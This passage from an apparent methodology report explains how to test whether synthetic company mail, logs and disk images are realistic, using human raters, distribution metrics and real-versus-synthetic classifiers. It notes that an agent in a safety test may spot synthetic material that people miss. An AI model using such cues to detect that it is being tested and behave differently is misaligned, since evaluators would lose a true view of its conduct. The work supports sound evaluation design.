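Employees of the company that supplied the reference corpus know things outsiders don't, such as who would never write to whom. But they may recognize real messages because they remember them, which would make the synthetic records look less realistic than they are. Employees of a similar company avoid this problem. Subject experts can catch mistakes in the substance of the work, while heavy users of language models know the stylistic patterns in their output. Since one successful verifier is enough to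 refute a claim of realism, the tester should recruit the strongest raters available and let them read plenty of real records first.

### What sixty judgments can establish

Suppose that raters pick the real record in 36 of 60 forced choices, or 60%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 71%. It includes 50%, so the score is not significantly above chance, but this does not show that people could not tell the records apart, because the true rate could also be as high as 71%. At that rate the TV would be at least 0.24, enough for a good verifier to correctly classify a mailbox of fifty independent messages as real or synthetic about 96% of the time, even if the only evidence were a difference in habits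 such as signing off with "Thanks".

A test of this size is also likely to miss a real difference. With 60 judgments, raters need at least 39 correct answers to reach significance at the usual 5% level. Raters whose true accuracy was 60% would fall short about three times in four.

To support a claim that raters cannot tell the difference, the tester should set limits on their accuracy in advance, such as 45% and 55%, and require the whole confidence interval to lie between them. Even if the raters are guessing, the tester needs about 1,050 judgments for an 80% chance of meeting this requirement. The claim would cover only those raters, since others might do better.

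These calculations assume that the judgments are independent. If six people make ten judgments each, a sharp-eyed rater contributes ten good answers and a careless one ten poor ones. The usual correction divides the number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 60 judgments are worth only about 32, and the interval widens to between 43% and 75%. A similar correction applies when several people judge the same records, because an easy fake is easy for all of them.

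### Comparison data and agreement between raters

The human study closest to company records concerns security logs. In *Chimera*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated three organizations of 20 people, with language-model agents as the employees, and recorded the agents' activity in a dataset called ChimeraLog. They asked five experts, each with at least five years' experience in security and AI, to rate 100 log entries each from ChimeraLog, CERT (Glasser and Lindauer's synthetic data) and TWOS (recorded from real university students in a five-day security competition). The entries covered logins, emails, web visits and file operations, and half of each sample came from attacks.

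The experts used a scale from 1 to 5 to answer questions such as whether the timing fitted a typical workday and whether they would believe the entry came from a real production environment. ChimeraLog averaged 4.20, TWOS 4.25 and CERT 1.78.

The simulated logs were clearly more convincing than CERT, but CERT was easy to beat because Glasser and Lindauer wrote its text mainly for topic analysis. The CERT email that Yu and colleagues print as an example is about a ballet.

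TWOS is also a weak stand-in for a real company. Its owners masked names, dates and times with random codes, so a team appears in one message as "Team YUVPW30NCW". In an earlier preprint of the study, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the masking left many exchanges brief and incomplete, and that the competitors were active around the clock, unlike office workers. A score close to that of TWOS therefore means that the simulated logs are about as believable as heavily censored records of a student contest. Unmasked records from a real firm might have scored higher.

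Yu and colleagues shuffled the entries, but they do not report hiding which dataset each one came from. Hiding it would have been difficult because CERT is well known among insider-threat researchers, and anybody could learn to recognize the codes in TWOS after a few entries.

They also report high agreement between the experts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. This measure is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

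where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

Much of that 0.87 could come from the low quality of CERT. Suppose each expert had given every ChimeraLog and TWOS entry a 4 or a 5 at random, and every CERT entry a 1 or a 2 at random, in the proportions that produce the published averages. Alpha would then be about 0.88, even though the experts had no shared opinion about which entries within a dataset looked fake. Calculating alpha separately for each dataset would show whether they agreed on this. Even if they agreed perfectly, they could all share the same mistaken idea of what real logs look like.

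The choice of experts may have helped ChimeraLog too. Yu and colleagues print one of its emails, which they consider richer and more natural than the mail in TWOS. In it, an engineer answers a colleague under the heading "Potential Roadblocks & Mitigation", with two neat paragraphs that each name a problem and its remedy. Someone who edits language model output every day would probably suspect at once that a model wrote it.

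### Plausible letters that experts recognized

A better-controlled study of medical letters shows that records can be plausible and still be easy to identify as synthetic. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write letters in the style of British epilepsy clinics, starting from ten edited real letters. Two neurologists independently judged the same 60 letters without knowing which were real. They classified each letter as written by a doctor, synthetic but doctor-like, or synthetic and not doctor-like.

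| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real letters recognized as written by a doctor | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic letters taken for a doctor's | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| Synthetic letters judged at least doctor-like | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| Overall accuracy at telling real from synthetic | 98.3% | 88.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 real and 30 synthetic letters in which one neurologist mistook one synthetic letter for a real one and the other mistook seven. The first neurologist's result implies a TV of at least about 0.97, before allowing for sampling error.

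The neurologists nevertheless found the letters clinically coherent and generally convincing. The second neurologist accepted 87% of them as believable, and a tester who had asked only about believability could have reported just that figure. It may be the relevant figure for building training data, and models trained on these letters did work well on real ones. For a safety test, the 98% matters more, because an agent could also find a letter believable and still recognize it as synthetic.

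The two neurologists disagreed far more about what counts as doctor-like than about which letters were real, probably because one had a stricter idea of the term. Whether a letter is real has a correct answer, so judging it depends less on personal standards.

Their comments are as useful as their scores. They noticed that the letters were too thorough, which reminded them of American insurance paperwork, and that they listed examinations unusual at a routine British follow-up. Some appointments were implausibly close together, and the narrative was tidier than a doctor's dictation. An ordinary reader would have missed several of these faults. The letters also used the word "per" too often. Gan and colleagues had built their descriptions of seizures from templates such as "1 per day", so the generator may have been repeating the format of its instructions.

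### When raters may abstain

A small change in the instructions, such as letting raters abstain, can make the results of a forced-choice test very hard to interpret. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 business documents for *ExtractBench Pro*, a benchmark for software that extracts data from PDFs. They showed six volunteers without special expertise pairs of pages, one from the benchmark and one from documents that real customers had sent to an extraction service, and asked them to pick the real page or abstain. The volunteers picked the real page in 37.9% of cases, compared with 23.8% for the earlier benchmark *ExtractBench*.

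Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that 37.9% is well below the 50% of a coin toss and conclude that the documents are reasonably realistic. But 50% is the chance level only if everyone has to answer. They report neither the number of abstentions nor the number of pairs. If their percentages count abstentions in the total, the accuracy of the answers that volunteers did give depends entirely on the missing number:

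| Share of pairs on which volunteers abstained | Accuracy on the rest, *ExtractBench Pro* | Accuracy on the rest, *ExtractBench* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 24% |
| 24% | 50% | 31% |
| 40% | 63% | 40% |
| 52% | 79% | 50% |
| 60% | 95% | 60% |

The same 37.9% could therefore come from people who mostly mistook the synthetic page for the real one, people who were guessing, or people who were nearly always right when they answered. If the percentages exclude abstentions, the volunteers chose the synthetic page 62% of the time, which would also mean that the two kinds of page differ.

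The comparison with the older benchmark is more informative because *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) consists largely of real documents and real government forms, with some synthetic lists. In many of those pairs both pages were real, so the question had no correct answer, a point that Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not mention. The 23.8% is therefore close to a real-versus-real baseline, the score a method gives when both samples are real. If volunteers abstained about equally often in the two tests, the rise of 14 points suggests that they found signs of synthesis in the newer documents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues identify two likely signs, handwriting made with a font and missing company logos.

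A tester can keep abstentions from shifting the chance level away from 50% by requiring an answer and a confidence score for every pair. If people must be free to abstain, counting each abstention as half a correct answer brings the chance level back to 50%.

### Who recognizes machine-written text

General research on machine-written text helps show which raters to recruit. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) found that untrained people could not distinguish human writing from that of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. Later results have often been similar. Of the 24 results on text in Ramos's review of papers from 2025 and 2026, only two were clearly above chance.

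That count understates how well people do, because Ramos calculated each confidence interval from the number of raters and ignored how many texts each rater judged. In a study by Goodman and colleagues, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy program identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the interval for that result runs from about 33% to nearly 100%, so Ramos's method does not count it as above chance. Other expert readers did much worse on similar material. Vaccaro and colleagues, for example, found that readers of medical school applications were right 56% of the time.

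Russell and colleagues found a plausible reason for such differences. Among their first five raters, the four who rarely or never used language models for writing performed close to chance, while one who edited AI-written text every day was almost perfect. They then recruited four other frequent users, who did about as well. On the first 60 articles, the frequent users flagged 92.7% of the AI-written articles and 4.0% of the human ones. The other raters flagged 56.7% and 51.7%, so their H − F was only 0.05. Yet these raters were nearly as confident as the frequent users (an average of 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39), so a tester cannot use raters' confidence to judge their accuracy.

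The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of the 300 articles in the five sets. These users received no training or feedback. Paraphrasing the AI-written articles did not help disguise them, and neither did instructions meant to make the model write more like a human.

Individual raters were less dependable. One of the five did well on articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but caught only five of 30 by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the 30 that o1-Pro had written to sound human. This rater took informality as a sign of a human author. A tester who hired only this rater would have concluded that the newest model's articles were indistinguishable from human writing.

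The frequent users looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. The inexperienced raters tended to assume the opposite, and they treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI. That rule would work particularly badly for company mail, much of which is neutral in tone whoever writes it.

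It is uncertain how well these skills carry over to a synthetic organizational corpus. The articles were hundreds of words long, while a message like "550, Leeds" is too short to contain cues such as an optimistic ending. But a rater who reads a whole thread has more text to judge, and can notice if everyone in it writes alike. The models in the study date from 2024, and the failure on o1-Pro suggests that testers should retest their raters whenever they change the generator.

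### Faults that raters cannot see

Current language models can recognize machine-written text that most people would accept. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

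Having people rewrite synthetic text may not solve the problem. Desai and colleagues found that when a person wrote a text in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 still recognized the ideas as a model's 98% of the time. They used essays, news, fiction and similar material rather than office email, and short messages may be harder to identify. But an agent in a safety test could well be better at detecting synthetic material than the people who approved its test environment.

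An agent can also read data that people cannot. Yu and colleagues left system calls and network traffic out of their human study because the experts could not have interpreted them. These make up more than 22 billion of the roughly 25 billion records in ChimeraLog, so the ratings cover only the record types that make up about 8% of the dataset. Few people would check whether the identification numbers in a hundred email headers are all even, but an agent with a programming tool could do so in seconds.

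Raters miss other faults because their sample is too small to contain them. If one message in a thousand mentions a company called ACME, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none, although a corpus of 500,000 messages would contain 500. Repetition is even harder to catch. If a generator made those 500,000 messages from 10,000 templates, with 50 messages from each, every message would have 49 near-copies, but a rater who reads 30 random messages would have only about a 4% chance of seeing two from the same template.

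Testers can reduce this problem by having people judge whole threads or mailboxes, which also shows raters the timing, gaps and relationships, but this is expensive. Russell and colleagues paid their raters $2 for each article of under 1,000 words. At a similar rate per word, judging a mailbox of 500 emails of 90 words each would cost about $90, and the 1,050 judgments needed to show that raters are guessing would cost roughly $95,000. By contrast, a program can search the entire corpus for repeated sentences at almost no cost.

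## Statistical comparison with real corpora

A program can measure every record in a synthetic corpus and its reference corpus, but the tester has to decide which features to measure and how large a difference matters.

### What to measure in a mail archive

Message length is strongly skewed in real mail. Most messages are a few lines long and a few contain whole reports, so the mean is well above the median and testers should compare full distributions instead of averages. Vocabulary growth is the number of different words, V, in the first n words of a corpus. In natural text it roughly follows

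V = K n^β

where K and β are constants and β is often between 0.4 and 0.7. At β = 0.5, four times as much text contains twice as many different words. Real mail keeps adding names, order numbers and misspellings, whereas call records built from 42 fixed sentences, like the old ones of Gruenbaum and colleagues, run out of new words almost at once.

Two messages are near-duplicates if they share most of their text. A common measure divides the number of five-word sequences that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Real archives contain a lot of shared text because people quote, forward and send announcements to everybody. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) started with the first 600 messages from one Enron employee's sent folder and had 369 left after removing quoted text and forwards that added no comment. The same filtering would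 remove far less than 38% of a synthetic corpus in which every message is newly written. But a generator that overuses certain sentences could match the real rate of duplication without forwarding anything, so testers should also check whether the shared text comes from earlier in the same thread.

A person's degree is the number of people they exchange mail with. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,848 addresses and 104,449 links in the Enron corpus, or about three links per address, where a link from A to B means that A has written to B. But the 158 people whose mailboxes are in the archive wrote to an average of about 141 addresses each. Much of this difference comes from how the archive was collected, since most other addresses appear only when their owners wrote to or heard from one of those 158 people. A tester with complete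 mailboxes for an invented firm should therefore keep only a similar fraction of them before comparing its network with Enron's.

Di Cursi and colleagues also found that contacts fall into layers by frequency of communication. Most of the Enron users active in 2001 had four to seven layers, from a few people they wrote to very often to an outermost layer of about 50 people. A synthetic employee who writes equally often to every teammate has no such layers.

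Degree distributions usually have heavy tails, meaning that a few people have far more contacts than everyone else. *Statistical Network Topology for Crisis Informetrics* (2015) describes Enron's daily distributions as power laws because they look like straight lines on logarithmic plots. This is weak evidence, since other skewed distributions can look nearly straight too. *Can AI Invent Realistic Data?*, from the Luxembourg School of Business, describes a study in which GPT-4o invented figures for cities, web pages and companies. The exponents were about 1.65, which is plausible, when researchers asked only for realistic data, but rose to between 3 and 5, which means too few extreme values, when they asked for a power law. The web traffic produced by the second request looked right on a plot but fitted a power law badly. Someone building a corpus who asks a model for heavy-tailed email activity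 could well get the same result.

Thread depth is the number of messages in the longest chain of replies. Real threads are mostly short, and many messages get no answer. *The Enron Email Corpus*, an online analysis, gives a rough idea of how many. It excluded group announcements and routine notices from the part of the archive under study, which left about 50,000 messages. About 15,000 of these came from people to whom the mailbox's owner never wrote. Enron's messages lack the header fields that link a reply to its original, so testers have to reconstruct threads from subject lines and quoted text. They should do the same with the synthetic mail, even if its generator recorded the true threads.

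### Timing, and two real archives side by side

People send mail in bursts. A standard measure uses the gaps between one person's messages:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap and σ its standard deviation. B is −1 if the gaps are all equal, about 0 if messages arrive at random at a constant rate, and close to 1 if long silences separate rapid exchanges. The thread about the 400 brackets, with its messages exactly an hour apart, scores −1.

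The burstiness measure B also depends on the number of messages. With n gaps between messages, it cannot exceed (√(n−1) − 1)/(√(n−1) + 1), which is 0.33 for five gaps and 0.5 for ten. The average employee in the smallest corpus of Sutradhar and colleagues sends about six emails, which gives about five gaps, too few to look as bursty as a real employee over two years. Testers should therefore compare people with similar numbers of messages. The period a corpus covers similarly limits reply delays, the times between messages and their first answers. Some real replies arrive after months, too late to appear in a corpus that covers one quarter.

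In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these features in Enron emails from 2000 to 2002 and in ten years of public mailing lists from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

| | Enron | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| People | 149 | 1,104 |
| Emails | about 34,000 | about 165,000 |
| Reciprocity | 0.30 | 0.28 |
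| Transitivity (how often two contacts of one person are also in contact) | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Burstiness | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Share of mail sent at weekends | 7% | 27% |
| Strength of the 24-hour rhythm (1 if every day is the same) | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The two archives are similar in reciprocity but very different in timing. The IETF lists have almost no weekend lull, since their weekend share of mail is close to the 29% expected if people wrote equally often every day.

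The name "Enron" can refer to several corpora. *A survey of statistical network models* (2009) gives 619,446 messages for the original release and 200,399 for a cleaned version. Di Cursi and colleagues count 495,554 unique emails, but only 91,990 in the part they analyze, and Miao and colleagues use about 34,000. A tester has to state which version served as the reference, and has to clean the synthetic corpus in the same way.

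The Enron archive is also unreliable for estimating how much email people write. Di Cursi and colleagues found that it averaged 0.93 messages per person per day, with a standard deviation of 1.14. An archive of one public figure's mail, which came out of a legal investigation, averaged 21.79 per day. Deleted mail probably explains some of Enron's low average.

### Comparing whole distributions of text

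Testers can also compare what the messages are about, which none of these measurements covers. They convert each message into an embedding and measure the distance between the real and synthetic sets of embeddings.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two texts:

MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(synthetic, synthetic) − 2 × average k(real, synthetic)

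Suppose two real messages have an average similarity of 0.36, two synthetic ones 0.50, and a real and a synthetic one 0.40. Then MMD² is 0.36 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.06. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be equal and the result would be 0. When Sun and colleagues compared their corpus with Onyx's data, they reported similarities within each collection but not between them. Two companies writing about entirely different things could score the same on such a comparison.

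With cosine similarity as k, MMD detects only a difference between the average directions of the embeddings. A function that falls off with distance, such as exp(−|x − y|²/2s²), can in principle detect any difference between the two distributions of embeddings, although the choice of s affects how much data is needed.

The Fréchet distance treats each corpus's embeddings as a normal distribution and compares the means (the centers) and covariances (the shapes) of the two distributions. It ignores any other differences. It also needs many texts to estimate the covariance, which has about 500,000 separate entries for a 1,000-number embedding.

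MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE*, replaces the clouds with histograms:

1. Convert each real and each synthetic text into an embedding. The default is GPT-2 Large.
2. Pool all the embeddings and sort them into clusters of similar texts, 500 by default.
3. Count the share of real texts in each cluster, P, and the share of synthetic texts, Q.
4. For each weight λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and calculate the divergences KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R), where KL(P‖R) is the sum over clusters of P log(P/R).
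5. Plot exp(−5 KL(Q‖R)) against exp(−5 KL(P‖R)) for every λ, and take the area under the curve.

The result is 1 if the histograms are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. KL(Q‖R) is large if the generator writes things that people rarely write, and KL(P‖R) is large if it leaves out things that people do write, such as the off-topic chatter missing from many synthetic company corpora.

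Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on web text generated by GPT-2. MAUVE was 0.02 when the model always chose the most likely next token, which makes it repeat itself, and 0.88 when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. The slope of the word-frequency curve, a much simpler statistic, was equally close to that of human text in both cases. MAUVE's ranking of eight versions of GPT-2 had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of which text seemed most human. The Fréchet distance did worse than MAUVE on one check because it improved as the texts got longer, even though GPT-2 was known to become less coherent in long texts.

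These rankings are fairly robust. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced GPT-2's embeddings with RoBERTa's, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.993. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.971 in a later test with different models. MAUVE is therefore useful for choosing the better of two generators.

Judging whether a single corpus is realistic requires the score's actual value, which is much less stable. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a study of synthetic biomedical text, found that weaker embedding models gave the same synthetic data higher scores. Several popular embedding models also process only the first 75 to 256 tokens of a text. Using fewer clusters raises the score as well. *RankGen* (2022) found that the score tends to fall as the number of texts grows and to be higher for short texts. Five runs of the same model gave scores from 0.759 to 0.803.

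Part of this instability is sampling noise. If a tester draws two samples of 5,000 texts from the same real archive and sorts them into 500 equally common clusters, each cluster holds about ten texts from each sample. Chance alone then makes the histograms differ by a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.18. Larger samples do not reduce this noise if the tester follows the usual advice to use one cluster for every ten texts, because the number of texts per cluster stays the same.

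Clustering also misses small faults. A message that ends "with full visibility across teams" would probably land in the same cluster as one without the phrase, though the phrase would soon reveal that the corpus is synthetic.

In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced words near the beginning of texts with random ones and found that the MAUVE score hardly changed. MAUVE usually represents a text by a language model's internal state at the last token. Emails often end with a signature, a legal disclaimer or a quoted message, so the score could mostly reflect those. Testers should remove these endings before computing MAUVE and compare them separately.

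Their own measure, SOL, represents each text by the model's states at all of its tokens. They tested it by gradually replacing a sample of real web texts with copies of a single text. SOL rose sharply, but perplexity, a common measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9 because it scores each text separately and the copied text was unsurprising. Perplexity also would not reveal this fault in a synthetic company corpus where every employee sends the same well-written email.

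### When every difference is significant

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a standard way to compare one feature, such as message length, in two samples. It uses the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

where F(x) is the share of real messages with at most x words and G(x) is the share of synthetic ones. With n messages on each side, the gap is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 √(2/n).

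| Messages on each side | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 |

With 100,000 messages in each corpus, the synthetic corpus fails the test if 50.7% of its messages have at most 60 words, compared with 50.0% of the real ones. A generator is unlikely to come that close on every feature, and messages from two departments of the same company would probably fail too. With 100 messages in each corpus, the synthetic corpus can pass despite a gap of 19 percentage points. The result therefore depends heavily on how many messages the tester collected.

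The size of the largest gap between the cumulative length distributions, D, is more useful than its statistical significance. Apart from sampling error, D is a lower bound on the total variation distance. A verifier who judges only by whether a message is longer or shorter than the length where the gap is widest is right about ½ + D/2 of the time. At D = 0.006, this is 50.3% for one message and about 52% for fifty independent ones, a negligible advantage over guessing for most purposes. At D = 0.19, it is about 60% for one message and 91% for fifty.

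D is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference is that does not grow just because the sample does. Another is the earth mover's distance, which for message length is the area between the two cumulative curves. It has the advantage of being in the same units as the data, so if every synthetic message were 12 words too long, the distance would be 12 words.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov thresholds also assume that messages are independent, but messages from the same employee resemble each other. Suppose 100,000 messages come from 150 people, and the correlation between messages by the same person is 0.1. The correction used for human raters reduces the effective sample size to about 1,500 independent messages, which raises the smallest significant gap from 0.6 to about 5 points. A tester can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole employees instead of single messages and measuring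 how much D varies.

### How far apart two real corpora are

An effect size is still hard to interpret without a real-versus-real baseline. To get one, the tester calculates the same distance between two sets of real records, with the same cleaning, sample size and embedding model. When Kornhardt and colleagues did this for web text, real text scored 2.07 on SOL against other real text, while text from a standard language model trained on the same kind of data scored 22.2.

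A baseline that compares two samples from one source measures little more than sampling noise, which makes it too strict for company records. Departments within a company differ in their work and habits, and two companies differ even more. A synthetic company is supposed to resemble a real company rather than duplicate a particular one, so the distance between the Enron and Avocado email corpora is a fairer standard than the distance between two random halves of Enron.

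The Enron and IETF figures show that each feature needs its own baseline. Reciprocity differs by only 0.02 between the two archives, so an invented firm with a reciprocity of 0.5 would stand out from both. The share of weekend mail differs by 20 points, so a firm with 15% would fall between them. But the IETF is not a company, so a baseline that includes its weekend mail is too lenient for an office. Comparing Enron with Avocado instead would be better, though one pair of firms gives only one distance per feature, and another pair might be much closer or farther apart.

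A tester with access to a large company's records can use the distances between its departments as a baseline. Ten departments, for example, form 45 pairs, and the tester can see where the distance between a synthetic department and a real one falls among those 45 distances. A distance larger than all of them suggests a fault, or perhaps only a different line of business. A distance much smaller than nearly all of them is also suspicious, because the generator may have copied real messages. The tester can check for copying by searching for long passages that appear in both corpora.

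### Generators fitted to the reference corpus

A statistical match between synthetic and real data is weaker evidence of realism if the builder used the matching features to generate the synthetic data. Urdiales, Jennings and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Methods for Generating Synthetic Email Data Sets*, measured who wrote to whom at Enron and when. They used these statistics to simulate companies of any chosen size and email threads among their employees, ignoring message content. They evaluated the method by comparing features of the synthetic email with those of the Enron email.

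Comparing a synthetic corpus with the real corpus used to build its generator is a sensible way to find programming errors. But a generator that takes its sending times from the Enron corpus should produce similar sending times, so a match is only weak evidence that the mail is realistic in other ways. It is no evidence that the text is realistic, because a corpus in which every message consisted of the word "test" could also match.

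Stronger evidence comes from data or features that the builder did not use for fitting. Miao and colleagues gave their simulations 32 days of Enron mail and compared the output with what employees sent over the next eight days. The simulated employees were agents running GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. At first the agents stopped starting conversations, and messaging stopped. When the researchers fed in the real messages of 10% of employees, the others kept writing but wrote too much. Knowing the history did not make the network realistic either, since its error in reciprocity was 0.44, compared with 0.17 for a network with randomly shuffled links.

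When agents checked their mail at times chosen from each person's usual hours instead of at fixed intervals, the error in the daily rhythm fell from 0.58 to 0.22. But the error in the ratio of weekend to weekday mail rose from 0.55 to 0.98, because the record of usual hours did not include days of the week.

A Hawkes process solved most of the timing problem. This is a statistical model in which each person has a base rate of writing for every hour of the week, and each message briefly makes another more likely. Used without language models, it reduced the weekend error to 0.02 and the error in the daily rhythm to 0.08. It reproduced short sequences, such as A writing to B, B writing back and A writing again, less accurately, with an error of 0.33. That error was 0.27 when the Hawkes process set the times and the agents chose the recipients. The paper's tables include no comparison of one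 real week with another, so it is unclear how much of the 0.27 is ordinary variation between weeks.

A generator can match a statistic by writing nonsense. Pillutla and colleagues built a text generator that chose the first 15% of each text's tokens at random, then picked the rest to bring the overall perplexity close to that of human text. It succeeded, but its MAUVE score was only 0.06. Builders who know which features a tester will measure can similarly match those features without making the corpus realistic, often unintentionally, so a tester should withhold some features until the corpus is finished.

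### Disk images that are too young

Voigt and colleagues' study of disk images shows how much synthetic data can differ from real data when its builders have not tuned it to the measurements. They used an automated tool to measure 25 public synthetic images, 37 internal ones that universities and other institutions use for teaching or demonstrations, and 11 real ones, all from Windows computers. The figures below are medians, and all but the first row cover only Windows 10.

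| | Public synthetic | Internal synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from installation to last shutdown | 22.8 | 21.1 | 720.2 |
| Logins | 6 | 17 | 619 |
| Installed applications | 24 | 19 | 79.5 |
| Files in user folders | 9,900 | 4,000 | 118,000 |

The synthetic computers were new and almost unused. Their builders installed Windows, acted out an invented crime for a few weeks and copied the disk. Many also had an older 4:3 screen shape, probably because they were virtual machines. The researchers expected changes to the system clock to indicate tampering, but the real Windows 10 machines, on which nobody had tampered with the time, had a median of 15 such changes, compared with medians of 8.5 and 4 on the synthetic ones.

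One public disk image spans 1,809 days, longer than any of the real ones, but records only 33 logins and no website visits. A tester who checked each feature separately would give it full marks for age, although so little activity over almost five years is less believable than the same history on a new computer.

These figures come from personal computers, so they do not apply to company records, but synthetic company records could easily have the same fault. A simulation that begins on the day the company is founded, or covers only one quarter, produces no old drafts, abandoned projects or mail from people who left years ago. Testers can check for this by comparing the age distribution of files, or the share of messages that involve former employees, in the synthetic and real corpora.

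The real images came from the researchers' own computers, and only five ran Windows 10. Four of those five had more than 100 logins, which is enough to show that 6 is low but not to establish how many are normal. Voigt and colleagues say that their results are not representative. Firefox, for example, was on 64% of the real machines, although it accounts for under 7% of desktop browsing worldwide. Matching this reference set exactly would produce computers like those of a few forensics researchers, just as matching the Enron corpus exactly would produce email like that of energy traders in 2001.

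## Classifiers trained to separate real from synthetic text

A classifier learns which features distinguish a real corpus from a synthetic one, so it can find differences that no tester thought to measure.

### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a general way to use a classifier to test whether two samples come from the same source. Applied to company mail, it has five steps:

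1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic messages and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that a message is synthetic.
4. Run it on the held-out messages, count a probability above one half as the answer "synthetic", and calculate the share of correct answers.
5. Compare this accuracy with chance.

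The test has to use held-out messages because a flexible classifier can memorize its training messages and score 100% on them even if the two sources are identical. On n held-out messages from identical sources, its accuracy would vary around ½ with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The distance from chance, in standard deviations, is therefore

z = 2√n × (accuracy − ½)

Suppose the held-out set contains 100 real and 100 synthetic messages, and the classifier labels 116 of the 200 correctly, for an accuracy of 58%. Random guessing would average 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so z is about 2.3. Guessing would score this high only a little over 1% of the time, so the two corpora probably differ. The size of the difference is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 51% to 65%.

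Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the probability that the test detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 58%, the test has about a 73% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level with 200 held-out messages. An 80% chance requires about 620 messages if the true accuracy is 55%, and about 15,500 if it is 51%. Holding out more messages for testing leaves fewer for training, which matters when the reference corpus is small.

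Accuracy ignores how confident the classifier was. Suppose 10 of 100 synthetic messages contain a stock phrase, none of 100 real ones do, and the messages are otherwise alike. A classifier that has learned the phrase is right 55% of the time, which is not significant. But if the phrase had nothing to do with the source, the chance that all ten messages containing it were synthetic would be less than one in a thousand. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes a test that can detect such differences because it uses the classifier's estimated probabilities instead of its accuracy.

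### What high and low accuracy mean

High accuracy on held-out messages shows that the corpora differ, but not that the difference matters. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found this with programs that generated pictures of faces and bedrooms. Their classifiers separated real from generated pictures almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. When the researchers replaced the pixels with the output of a network trained on natural photographs, the classifiers' scores distinguished better generators from worse ones.

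Testers of synthetic company mail can also choose between character-level and embedding-based classifiers. A character-level classifier may distinguish real from synthetic mail because the generator writes curly apostrophes and the archive has straight ones. An embedding-based classifier will respond mostly to content, which makes it more useful for choosing between two generators. Both matter for a safety test, because the agent also sees character-level differences such as apostrophes.

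Two sets of real documents can also be easy to separate. In another experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning conference papers from different fields, such as neuroscience and learning theory. With only 138 to 394 held-out papers, their neural-network test detected the difference essentially every time. A tester therefore needs a real-versus-real baseline, such as the same classifier's score when trained to separate Enron from Avocado. If that score is 95%, a score of 95% against a synthetic company is not evidence that the company looks artificial.

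Accuracy at chance shows only that this classifier, with these features and this much training data, found no difference. A classifier that counts words can't detect that four messages are exactly an hour apart. To check the classifier, the tester can plant a known fault in a copy of the real mail, such as a stock phrase in 30% of the messages, and see whether the classifier can separate the altered copy from unaltered mail. If it can't, its failure on the synthetic corpus is very weak evidence that the corpus is realistic. The tester can also train the classifier on half of the data and then on all of it. If accuracy is higher with all of the data, more data would probably raise it further.

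### Confounds and their remedies

A classifier can also succeed because of a confound, a difference that comes from the age, handling or selection of the records rather than from how realistic the synthetic ones are.

| Clue | How it reveals the answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Enron's mail is from around 2001 and the synthetic mail from 2026 | Shift both to the same period and remove mentions of datable products and events |
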